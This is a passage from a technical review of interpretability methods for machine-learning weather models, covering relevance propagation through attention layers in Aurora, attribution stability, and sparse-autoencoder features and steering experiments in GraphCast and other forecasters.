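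PARADIS learns explicit trajectories, which attention models lack, so a researcher can compare them directly with the wind. For one arbitrarily chosen place and date, the model drew information mostly from points within 1,080 km, about as far as a fast atmospheric wave travels in six hours. Maps of the learned wind speeds, averaged over the model's internal channels, also resembled the real winds at lead times of up to ten days. The published evidence that the learned motion is physical is therefore still mainly a resemblance between maps, even though the model has an operator built for advection. A stronger test would be to reverse the learned winds in the trained model and check whether weather systems move the other way.

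## Can tracing relevance back through the attention layers show what a forecast uses?

Attribution starts from the forecast, rather than changing a component and then looking at the forecast as ablation and patching do. The researcher picks one output, such as the pressure over Ireland in six hours, and calculates how much each input value contributed to it. An attention weight describes one mixing step in one layer, while an attribution covers all the layers, including the weights, the values and the small networks in between. Because it also covers the input grid, where wind and humidity are still separate, it can identify the contribution of humidity over the Atlantic, where an attention map from Aurora could only identify an Atlantic token.

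In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish two senses in which an input can be responsible for an output. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, and attribution is how much the input contributed to the output. Suppose a forecast equals $0.5a + 2b$, with $a = 4$ and $b = 0.1$, both in standard deviations from normal. The forecast is four times as sensitive to $b$ as to $a$, but $a$ contributes 2.0 of the 2.2 total. Correct maps of sensitivity and contribution would therefore highlight different places.

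### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers. The network first runs forward as usual, and the researcher saves all its internal values. The chosen output then receives a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one added to its sum, and this repeats layer by layer down to the input. If unit $i$ has value $a_i$ and feeds unit $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, its relevance is

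$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk} + \varepsilon\,s_k}\,R_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is the sign of the sum beside it. Without $\varepsilon$, the total relevance is the same in every layer, which Bach and colleagues call conservation. The small number $\varepsilon$ stops the fraction from exploding when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, at the cost of losing some relevance.

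The Ireland example shows how much. We hold the attention weights fixed and give a relevance of 1 to the first number in the head's output, which was 2.07.

| Sending patch | Contribution | Relevance with ε = 0 | Relevance with ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atlantic | 2.13 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| North | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Britain | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | 2.07 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

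With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, this step loses 11% of the relevance. Ten such steps would leave about a third of it, and units whose inputs nearly cancel would lose far more.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, including conservation of relevance, that many formulas satisfy, and they show that some of these formulas give misleading results. The relevance scores therefore depend partly on the rule chosen for each type of layer.

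### Two ways through an attention layer

Attention is the hardest layer to write a rule for, because a head multiplies its weights by its values and both depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that this dependence breaks conservation in vision transformers, as does layer normalisation, and that some methods get around the dependence by treating the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the values. Another method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights, then carries the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

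In a weather model, treating attention weights as constants could hide the wind's influence entirely. A head might use the wind over Ireland to choose an upwind patch and then copy that patch's humidity. With constant weights, the upwind humidity gets all of the head's relevance and the wind gets none, although the wind determined where the humidity came from. AttnLRP would assign some relevance to the wind.

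However, AttnLRP's equal-split rule can assign different relevances to the same inputs depending on the order in which the network multiplies them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one of the inputs to zero removes the whole 24. In the paper's tests on the language model BERT, holding the attention weights constant agreed better with the effect of actually removing a word, mainly because of the middle and late layers. But AttnLRP had done better on other tests, in which researchers insert or delete many inputs in order of relevance, so neither rule is clearly right.

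### Seasons and storms inside Aurora

In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Emma Kasteleyn and Ana Lucic applied LRP to the small version of Aurora. Before tracing relevance, they looked at how the model's internal values over a box around the United States differ from day to day at the bottleneck, the coarsest stage in the middle of the U-Net. They computed the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of each internal dimension over the box, then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

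Over 2005, the leading direction in Aurora's internal values accounted for 24.1% of the variance and separated winter from summer, while spring and autumn overlapped. It hardly changed when Kasteleyn and Lucic resampled the days 1,000 times (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical). The seasonal pattern is unsurprising, since the input weather also follows the seasons and the encoder receives the date. The same analysis of the raw input would show whether the network adds anything.

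The storm comparison used 17 days from the 2005 hurricane season on which the wind somewhere in the box reached 24 metres per second, and 30 calm days on which it stayed at or below 15. The storm days did not form a separate cluster. The third direction of this analysis was unstable under resampling, with a similarity of only 0.650.

The abstract concludes that storms "do not form a linearly separable cluster", which is more than the analysis can support. Each day is a vector of many hundreds of numbers, and in a space that large some flat boundary will almost always separate 17 points from 30 others. The analysis does show that storms don't dominate the variation. This is unsurprising, because it averages over a box of 26 by 60 degrees, and a storm 5 degrees across fills less than 2% of that box. A classifier tested on unseen days would be a proper test of whether Aurora represents storms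 separately.

### The Great Storm of 1987

The attribution concerns a cyclone that struck north-west Europe in October 1987. Kasteleyn and Lucic used the ε-rule, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, for linear and convolutional layers. Normalisation layers passed relevance through unchanged. Where a skip connection carries a vector past part of the network, they split the relevance equally between the two branches. If this includes the connection around each attention layer, the assumption is the same as in attention rollout, and a layer that changed its token by a tenth would still receive half the relevance.

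As with attention maps, relevance that passes through shifted windows has to return to each token's original position. Ordinary gradient software reverses the shift automatically, but LRP's altered backward pass needs an explicit inverse, so they added one.

The paper gives no rule for the softmax, so it isn't clear which route relevance took through the attention layers. The analysis used Zennit, which attaches rules to a network's modules and changes what each module sends backward. A step written as a plain function would presumably keep its ordinary gradient unless someone wrote a rule for it. The code is public and should show which route relevance took.

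For the 1987 storm, the relevance of temperature, wind and sea-level pressure was concentrated on the head of the cyclone and along its fronts, which a meteorologist would find sensible. On 1 January 2020, the comparison date, relevance lay on fixed geography such as the mountains of Scandinavia and differed between variables.

LRP maps call for caution because they partly reflect how far the weather is from average. LRP multiplies by the input value, so Higgs and colleagues group it with methods that weight a gradient by the input. Aurora's inputs are normalised, so average weather is close to zero and gets almost no relevance. A patch with pressure four standard deviations below normal gets eight times the relevance of a patch half a standard deviation below, even if the network treats both identically. A deep cyclone would therefore stand out on almost any such map. Plotting the normalised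 input next to the relevance would show how much of the pattern comes from the network.

The starting point matters even more. Kasteleyn and Lucic traced relevance back from the bottleneck rather than from a forecast, giving every internal value there over Europe a relevance equal to itself. The maps therefore exclude the final decoder and the decoding half of the backbone, with all its attention heads. They show what Aurora's internal state over Europe draws on halfway through the calculation, and later layers may leave much of it unused.

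This also weakens the claim about vertical structure. They report that surface wind contributes to internal features that encode the upper troposphere, at about 150 hPa, and infer that Aurora links surface anomalies to what happens above. But the relevance came from all the internal features at once, so it can't show that surface wind feeds the high-altitude ones in particular. Starting from the forecast wind at 150 hPa alone would test that. (Over Europe, 150 hPa is usually in the lower stratosphere anyway.)

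### What the masking test measured

To check the maps, Kasteleyn and Lucic masked the 1% of pixels with the highest relevance in a sector covering the North Atlantic and Europe, and compared the new forecast with the original. They did the same with a random 1% of pixels. The mean squared difference was $5.30 \times 10^4$ for the relevant pixels and $1.60 \times 10^4$ for the random ones, a ratio of 3.31.

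The paper describes this number inconsistently. The methods section defines it on forecast sea-level pressure over Europe, but the results section calls it degraded "latent reconstruction". Its size fits pressure in pascals much better than normalised internal values. If that reading is right, taking square roots shows that masking the relevant pixels changed the forecast by about 2.3 hPa, 1.8 times the change of about 1.3 hPa from masking random pixels. Both figures are differences from Aurora's unmasked forecast, not from the observed weather, so the test shows that masking changed the forecast but not that it made the forecast worse, as "degrades" implies.

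The random baseline is also easy to beat. The sector has about 100,000 quarter-degree pixels, so each mask removes about 1,000. If the small model uses one-degree patches like the full one, each patch has 16 pixels. If the relevant pixels form a solid block, masking them removes about 63 whole patches, an area about the size of Spain. Random pixels are spread over some 940 patches, and masking them usually removes only one of the 16 values in each. The neighbouring values can make up for most of that loss. Removing a deep low also changes the input more than removing ordinary weather does.

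The score of 3.31 may also partly reflect where the masked pixels are. Only 38% of the sector's pixels lie in the European region where the difference is measured. If pixels outside that region had no effect on its six-hour forecast, and squared differences grew in proportion to the number of pixels masked, masking random pixels inside Europe would score $1/0.38 \approx 2.6$ against the published baseline. This estimate is somewhat high because weather just west of the region does affect the forecast. Even so, a map that only identified Europe might achieve most of the 3.31 score. A much harder comparison would be to mask a coherent block of the same size inside Europe, over a different and equally strong weather system.

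The masking test was also run only once, on one storm, so nobody knows how much the ratio varies. The conference listing of *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* nevertheless refers to the structure of "cyclones". Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge that a single storm is only a start, that their sample was small, and that computing limits kept them to the small model. They also note that wind speed alone can't distinguish a gust from a rotating system, and that a linear method may merge spring and autumn because they are opposite phases of a cycle. Their conclusion that Aurora "does not rely on static geographical shortcuts" is harder to accept, because the map for 1 January 2020 highlights static geography.

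### From all the heads to one

The published maps don't show which attention heads a forecast relies on, because relevance passes back through all the heads in a layer together and the maps add up every route from the bottleneck to the input. If one head tracked the fronts and the rest did nothing useful, the map could look the same as if all the heads contributed equally.

LRP can score single heads, though. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did so for the encoder of a machine-translation model by stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest. A layer's output is a sum over heads, so the proportional rule also divides relevance between them. If one head adds 2.07 to an output value and another adds −0.50, the total is 1.57, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1.32 and −0.32. In Aurora, the researcher would have to hold the layer's scaling factor fixed. Scoring heads this way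 across a few hundred storms would give a list of heads worth ablating, with little more computation than the existing maps require.

### A correct map of an unphysical model

Even if all these problems were fixed and a map showed exactly what a model uses, the model could still be using the wrong things. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, tested this on convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on the same simulations and asked how the mean temperature of a small region depended on the state 20 steps earlier. Because the equations are known, they could compare the results with the correct sensitivities, computed from the equations by a program called an adjoint.

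| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity to the adjoint | Mean relative error of the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | near 0.3 | close to 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | near 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | near 0.3 | close to 2 |

The Swin Transformer, which uses the same kind of shifted windows as Aurora, forecast almost as well as the best network over those 20 steps. But its sensitivities formed scattered patches of mixed sign, whereas the adjoint's formed one continuous band leading upstream. A relative error above 1 is worse than that of a blank map. Chen and colleagues also changed the inputs by finite amounts and found that each network responded about as its own gradients predicted. The gradients therefore described the networks correctly, and the networks had learned unphysical dependencies. Attention itself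 doesn't seem to be the cause, since IFactFormer-RB uses it too.

Higgs and colleagues found something similar in the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. Their network explained 99.99% of the variance, but its sensitivities and attributions could be furthest from the physical ones in the states it forecast best. A good forecast score therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the physical dependencies. Neither experiment used a global weather model, and a larger network trained on more varied data may learn better dependencies.

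Most applications have no matched adjoint. For an El Niño model, Chen and colleagues instead checked whether the sensitivities were consistent across events, predicted the response to finite changes in the input, and agreed with known precursors. For these three checks, the Aurora study offers only a single event, one rough test with masked inputs, and a visual match with the fronts.

### Noise that moves the map

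An attribution can also be unstable. A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map each time and averages the maps. Averaging works if the noise only makes each map brighter or dimmer at random. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found that in a weather model the noise also moves the bright areas, so averaging blurs them.

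The study used a regional model of France with a 2.5 km grid and one-hour steps, and traced the model's rain forecast for Paris back to the west–east wind at 250 hPa. Adding noise of up to 40% of that wind's range increased forecast error by less than 1%, but moved the centre of the attribution map by 10–15 km on average. The map's brightest point moved by up to about 32 km in a one-hour forecast and 115 km in a five-hour one.

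They trace part of this movement to attention. In the notation used for heads earlier, if $\Delta$ is the gradient of the forecast with respect to a head's output, its gradient with respect to the tokens is

$$A^{\top}\Delta\,W_V^{\top} + \text{two terms that pass through the queries and keys}.$$

The attention pattern $A$ is a factor in the first term, so the gradient at each receiving token flows back to the places that token attended to. Suppose two patches 100 km apart have scores of 10.0 and 9.0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If noise changes the scores to 9.3 and 9.8, the weights become 0.38 and 0.62, and the centre of the attribution moves 35 km towards the second patch. If both patches hold similar air, the head's output barely changes, which would explain how an attribution map can shift without much change in the forecast.

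Essafouri and colleagues also point out, more generally, that standard self-attention has no fixed limit on how strongly its output can respond to a small change in its input. In an idealised model that treats tokens as particles attracting each other, slightly different starting positions can lead to different clusters.

WassersteinGrad replaces the average with one that takes distance into account. It turns each map into positive values that add up to one, like a pile of sand, and measures the difference between two maps by the effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. The effort counts the sand moved times the square of the distance. The combined map $\mu^*$ is the one with the smallest total effort to all $N$ noisy maps:

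$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_2^2(\mu, \mu_i).$$

If one map has a spike at 0 km and another has one at 30 km, their ordinary average has two half-height spikes, while $\mu^*$ has a single spike at 15 km. Computing $\mu^*$ exactly would take too long on a large grid, so the method uses a slightly blurred approximation. With 20 noisy maps, this takes 14.6 seconds, about twice as long as SmoothGrad. The method discards the sign of the gradient, but a variant restores it by multiplying the original gradient by $\mu^*$.

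The benefit is mostly stability. In one-hour forecasts for 100 cases of heavy rain over Paris, noise changed the pattern of the combined map about 21 times less than that of SmoothGrad's map. Part of this probably comes from blur, since the combined map spreads its values more widely and a completely uniform map would be perfectly stable. Faithfulness hardly improved. The faithfulness test masked the top 1% to 15% of pixels and counted how often this changed the forecast more than the average of five random masks did. For five-hour forecasts, the combined map scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016. This test is more thorough than the one on Aurora, but it has the same weakness of comparing with scattered pixels.

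The noise is also larger than its effect on the forecast suggests. In the main comparison, its standard deviation was 20% of the wind's range. If winds differ by 60 metres per second across the domain, that is 12 metres per second. The noise is drawn independently at every grid point, 2.5 km apart, so the perturbed wind doesn't resemble a real jet stream. Essafouri and colleagues suggest physically realistic perturbations as a next step. The small effect on the forecast might mean that the model makes little use of this wind to predict rain an hour ahead, which would leave little for the relevance map to show.

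Attention switching is still an untested explanation, because the experiments track the attribution map without recording whether any head changed its sources. The model also uses convolutions, which could be responsible instead, although one of the proposed causes, max pooling, doesn't apply because this model shrinks its maps in another way. Running the noisy inputs with the attention weights frozen at their noise-free values would distinguish the two explanations. If the map stopped moving, attention would be the cause, and the heads whose weights had changed most under noise would be worth examining.

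## Are learned features a better unit of physical meaning than heads?

If a head does several unrelated things, its ablation results and relevance scores are hard to interpret physically. Some researchers therefore look for physical meaning in features, which are directions in a model's internal space. Most of their work on weather models concerns GraphCast, a graph network without attention heads, so it provides only indirect evidence about heads.

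### Why a head may have more than one role

The head in the Ireland example already has two roles. The first number of its output, 2.07, comes almost entirely from the Atlantic. About half of the second, 0.39, comes from the north, 41% from Ireland itself, 9% from Britain and none from the Atlantic, even though both numbers use the same attention weights. If the first number stood for humidity and the second for spin, the head would bring in humidity from the west and spin from the north. Its attention map, with 71% of the weight on the Atlantic, would suggest only the humidity role.

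A head can also carry more quantities than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. Three quantities can share two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0) for moist air, (−0.5, 0.87) for warm air and (−0.5, −0.87) for strong spin. When only moist air is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values leaves only moist air at its correct strength. When moist and warm air are both present with strength 1, their dot products are about 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present with strength 1, the vectors sum to zero and none of the quantities can be recovered.

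Superposition suits features that are rare and seldom coincide, such as cyclones. Temperature has a value everywhere at every hour, so it probably needs its own direction. It isn't clear to what extent forecasting transformers use superposition. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) tested for it in transformers that forecast time series and concluded that they don't need it, but the paper examined their small per-token networks, not their attention heads.

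Conversely, several heads can jointly represent one concept. Their outputs add up, so one head might supply 0.4 of a humidity signal and another 0.6, and removing either one would do less damage than removing both.

Evidence that heads have several roles comes from language models. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they read text examples for the ten features most closely tied to it, and they estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate relies on human judgement of a few features per head, but it is high enough to matter even if it is somewhat off. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists many language-model heads with known functions and notes that researchers found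 them in predefined contexts. A head that copies names in one kind of sentence may do something else in another, and a "hurricane head" in a weather model might likewise have a different function outside hurricane season.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on internal vectors recorded from the first, whose own weights stay fixed. For an internal vector $x$, it computes

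$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The first equation is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. There are usually many more features than numbers in $x$. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds $x$ as a sum of feature directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

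$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, a constant times the sum of the activations, pushes most activations to zero.

This penalty also distorts the activations that remain. If $x$ contains a single feature of strength $a$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, slightly below the feature's true strength. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, chose this method for GraphCast after early experiments with the penalty left much of the dictionary unused.

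GraphCast stores a vector of 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on its internal mesh. MacMillan and Ouellette recorded 2.39 billion of these vectors after the eighth of 16 layers, using 40 years of ERA5 at six-hour intervals. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 features, at most 32 of which can be active at a point. An extra loss term keeps features from staying inactive. It trains any that have been inactive for the last 5 million vectors to reconstruct what the others missed.

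### Matching features to weather events

An SAE's features come without labels. MacMillan and Ouellette used a public dataset of crowdsourced outlines of three kinds of event: tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and atmospheric blocking (a high-pressure system that stays in place and diverts the westerlies). For each feature, they trained a probe that uses the feature's activation $\alpha$ at one mesh point to estimate the probability $\sigma(a\alpha + b)$ that the point lies inside an event. The curve $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and only $a$ and $b$ are learned.

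They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged points that are correct (precision) with the share of event points that the probe finds (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}} .$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correctly flagged points, false alarms and missed points. If a cyclone covers 10 points and the probe flags 15, 6 of them correctly, F1 is 12/25, or 0.48.

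The best cyclone feature, number 3243, has the same score. This is better than it sounds, because there are about 10,000 points outside cyclones for every one inside. A probe that found 90% of the cyclone points and raised a false alarm at one in 5,000 of the others would score only 0.46. For cyclones, the dictionary does much better than GraphCast's original 512 numbers, the best of which scored 0.01.

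Using learned features makes much less difference for atmospheric rivers. A single original activation value reached 0.30, and one of the dictionaries did worse. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that rivers are easy to find because they are so closely related to the amount of water vapour in the air. One of their river features was active along a well-known band of moist air that reached the western United States in February 2019.

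A later study, *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), found features that track a river's intensity and persist through GraphCast's layers, according to *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Tracking intensity is a stricter requirement than F1, which only tests whether a river is present.

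No feature in any of the dictionaries matched blocking. The best F1 was 0.1, which could be close to no skill. A probe that flags every point on the globe scores $2p/(1+p)$ if the event covers a fraction $p$ of the points. It would score 0.095 on an event that covered 5% of the points and 0.0002 on cyclones. F1 scores for different kinds of event therefore can't be compared without this baseline.

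GraphCast may not need a blocking feature. Meteorologists define blocking by how long it lasts, while the model takes two states six hours apart and forecasts the next six hours. It could move a high-pressure system correctly without representing whether the system will still be there next week. Alternatively, several features may cover different parts of a large block, which a probe on one feature would miss.

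### Seasons, sea ice and an untrained network

Some features vary with the time of day or year, and averaged over all features, activations vary most strongly with periods of a day, half a day, a year and half a year. MacMillan and Ouellette highlight two features that follow the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and the other in the Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. They infer that the model derives ice cover from other variables, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

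Much of that correlation could come from the season. Sea ice and the area of very cold air over the polar oceans both grow and shrink every year, so a feature for cold air over water would show a similar correlation. Comparing different years would be a better test. The sea-ice interpretation becomes much stronger if, after controlling for air temperature, the Arctic feature covers an unusually small area in Septembers with very little ice.

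MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights, and its features had daily and seasonal peaks too. Periodic features are therefore not evidence of learning, since even a random network passes on the cycles in its input. The random network's 20 most active features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked much more like weather.

The random-network control is valuable, and researchers could use it for attention maps too by drawing the maps for an untrained transformer. Here, however, the comparison is by eye, without an F1 score for the random network's best cyclone feature. That score matters because cyclones are extremes in wind and pressure, and random mixtures of the inputs might preserve enough of that signal for one of 4,096 features to detect them.

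### Features tied to the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features depend on the model's mesh. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and six rounds of subdivision add finer triangles. Points from the early rounds keep their long-distance connections, so they play a different role from the rest. Certain features are active mainly at these points, regardless of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call such features grid-locked and consider them undesirable for interpretation.

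Gu and Last (2026) tested this impression on the same dictionary in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. They rotated the input weather around the globe by five angles and checked whether each feature moved with it. They counted a feature as grid-locked if, at every angle, the correlation between its new and original activations was at least 0.5 higher at the same mesh points than at the rotated points. Six features met this standard.

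When Gu and Last set one of the six to zero, the 48-hour error in the height of the 500 hPa surface rose by 1.50 m, or 19%, averaged over six start dates in 2020. Removing another feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. Many of the other grid-locked features mattered less, especially those active at few points. Gu and Last conclude that a feature can be important to a forecast without having any physical meaning.

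The feature's role is less certain, because the evidence comes from zero ablation. If the feature's strength at each point hardly changes from date to date, removing it could upset the later layers even if it carried no information. Mean ablation, which would replace the feature's strength at each point with its average across dates, would test for this. Gu and Last suggest that such features may help carry local signals around the globe, but in a preliminary test, removing one hardly changed the effect of amplifying a vorticity feature.

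### Making hurricanes stronger and weaker

A feature can have a high F1 score without GraphCast using it. To test whether GraphCast uses cyclone feature 3243, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its activation by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida that started on 28 August 2021. They kept the part of each vector that the SAE can't reconstruct, so reconstruction errors did not affect the result. The hurricane got stronger as the factor increased, but its track stayed roughly the same. At a factor of 1.5, the storm intensified until it was physically unrealistic.

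They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. In a mature cyclone, the inward pull of low pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v .$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the circling wind, $g$ gravity and $f$ the Coriolis parameter. For a wind of 40 metres per second 50 km from the eye, at Ida's latitude, the first term on the right is about eleven times the second. A 10% stronger wind therefore requires a pressure surface about 20% steeper. For moderate factors, GraphCast's wind and pressure changed together in this way.

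The Aurora steering experiment lacked this kind of check. The check rules out an intervention that only strengthens the forecast wind, but the result may reflect the later layers more than the feature. Because GraphCast learned from decades of nearly balanced weather, the eight layers after the intervention and the forecast steps that follow might restore the balance after almost any disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette also raise this possibility.

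Gu and Last tested more storms and put numbers on the changes. They chose two features by their association with ERA5 fields, one for convection (number 2401) and one for low-level vorticity (number 3316), and altered them within 1,500 km of seven fast-growing cyclones. For a feature with activation $f$, the new value is

$$f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\,0),$$

where $f_{\text{normal}}$ is its usual activation at that place and season without a storm. With $\alpha = 0$ the feature returns to normal, and with $\alpha$ above 1 its response to the storm grows.

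Returning the convection feature to normal reduced the deepening of the seven forecast storms by a median of 2.5 hPa, and returning the vorticity feature to normal reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Doing the same to three control features that are active about equally often worldwide changed the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa. This contrast is weaker than it appears, because the controls were nearly inactive in the storms, at about 2% of the level of the convection features, so returning them to normal changed almost nothing inside the network. Pushes of equal size in random directions are a fairer control, but Gu and Last ran them only for a group of three convection features.

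GraphCast underestimates the strength of such storms, so they also tried amplifying the features. The table gives the median error in central pressure relative to ERA5 for each method of choosing $\alpha$.

| Forecast | Best α for each storm, chosen afterwards | α chosen from the other six storms |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 hPa | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 2.4 hPa | 7.4 hPa |
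| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 hPa | 2.5 hPa |
| Average error of the other storms added to the pressure | – | 2.3 hPa |

The 51% median error reduction that the abstract reports for the convection feature depends on choosing $\alpha$ with hindsight. When $\alpha$ was chosen from the other storms, the forecasts were worse than the unmodified ones. For Typhoon Haiyan, tripling the feature's response raised the error from 1.8 to 9.6 hPa. The vorticity feature does much better in this test, although a simple correction that doesn't use the network's internals does slightly better than that. ERA5 is also an easier target than the best measurements, since its central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher.

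All seven storms were in the Northern Hemisphere. Gu and Last amplified the convection group in five southern cyclones and reduced the error in four of them, but did not report results for the vorticity feature there. Southern cyclones spin the other way, so their vorticity has the opposite sign. Testing the feature on them would help show whether it represents cyclone strength or vorticity of a particular sign, because only a feature for cyclone strength should still work.

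### Five dictionaries from one model

These experiments use a single dictionary, but an SAE trained from different random starting weights can find different features. Liu and colleagues therefore trained five SAEs with different starting weights on the same layer of GraphCast. They compared the features with the position, intensity and low-pressure shape of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They measured the match in position by the F1 overlap between a feature's active points and the cyclone, and the match in shape by the rank correlation between the feature's activation and low pressure around the storm.

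In the main dictionary, feature 613 had a median F1 of 0.51 and a median rank correlation of 0.64. The next three features scored only 0.20, 0.19 and 0.15 for position. Feature 613 followed mature storms best. For Hurricane Dorian, its F1 reached 0.85 at the storm's peak, but the feature was weak and patchy while Dorian was forming and faded before the storm did.

Liu and colleagues measured how widely each attribute is spread across the features. They turned each feature's score into a share $p_i$ of the total and computed an effective number of features, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if four share it equally. This number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure shape and 703 for intensity. It was 4.4 for the overlap between position and shape, so a small group of features is related to both.

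The figure for intensity is probably a poor measure of how well features track intensity. Liu and colleagues scaled storm strength and feature response to run from 0 to 1, then rated features higher when the typical difference between the two was smaller. A feature that never responds has a typical difference of about 0.25. One that responded with the same 0.25 to every cyclone would have a smaller difference and count as related to intensity. Correlating response with strength across storms would exclude such features.

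Across the five dictionaries, the best position score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, so in some dictionaries no feature stands out as "the cyclone feature". In one dictionary, the best feature for position was not the best of the top four for pressure shape. Feature numbers also apply only within their own dictionary. For example, number 1710 tracks Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary but is the second-best cyclone feature in Liu and colleagues' main one.

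Liu and colleagues emphasise the pattern that did recur, in which several features share each attribute and a few combine position with shape. They found the same pattern in all 16 layers, again using five dictionaries for each. They also held each layer's best position feature fixed and compared it with the storm's position at the input time and six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature typically matched the input-time position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better.

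One advantage of heads as units is that a trained transformer has a fixed set of them, so two researchers who examine the fifth head of the third layer are examining the same thing. Learned features depend on a second training run, with its own random initialization and a dictionary size chosen by the researcher. MacMillan and Ouellette found the best cyclone scores with dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 features, and suspect that larger ones divide cyclones among several features, perhaps by ocean basin.

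### Dictionaries for other forecasting models

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream after the last block of SONNY, a small weather transformer with 20.5 million parameters. One SAE uses ReLU, and the other, KAN-SAE, learns a separate response curve for each feature. Cheon reports that KAN-SAE uses 975 of its 1,024 features, while the ReLU SAE uses 566.

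That comparison is biased towards KAN-SAE because the two counts use different criteria. A KAN-SAE feature counts as in use if its learned curve is large enough, whereas the usual test is whether the feature is ever active. The typical KAN-SAE feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, so the dictionary may not be very sparse. The ordinary SAE also reconstructed the internal vectors slightly better, explaining 86.6% of their variance against 84.2% for KAN-SAE.

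KAN-SAE's feature 590 peaked over western Europe on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. The closest feature in the ordinary SAE was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Both SAEs had a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. The heatwave feature overlaps a blocking high, but Cheon did not score it against labelled blocking events, so it is unclear whether it is the kind of blocking feature that MacMillan and Ouellette couldn't find.

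Adding the heatwave feature's direction to the residual stream warmed the 24-hour forecast by up to 1.42 °C on average over Europe, and the warming was almost exactly proportional to the size of the added vector. The vector was added after the last transformer block, so little besides the output layers remained to process it, and those layers would probably turn most directions into a proportional change in some variable. Adding random directions of the same length would show how unusual the heatwave direction's effect is. According to the abstract, steering also confirmed the typhoon feature, but the experiments steered only the heatwave feature.

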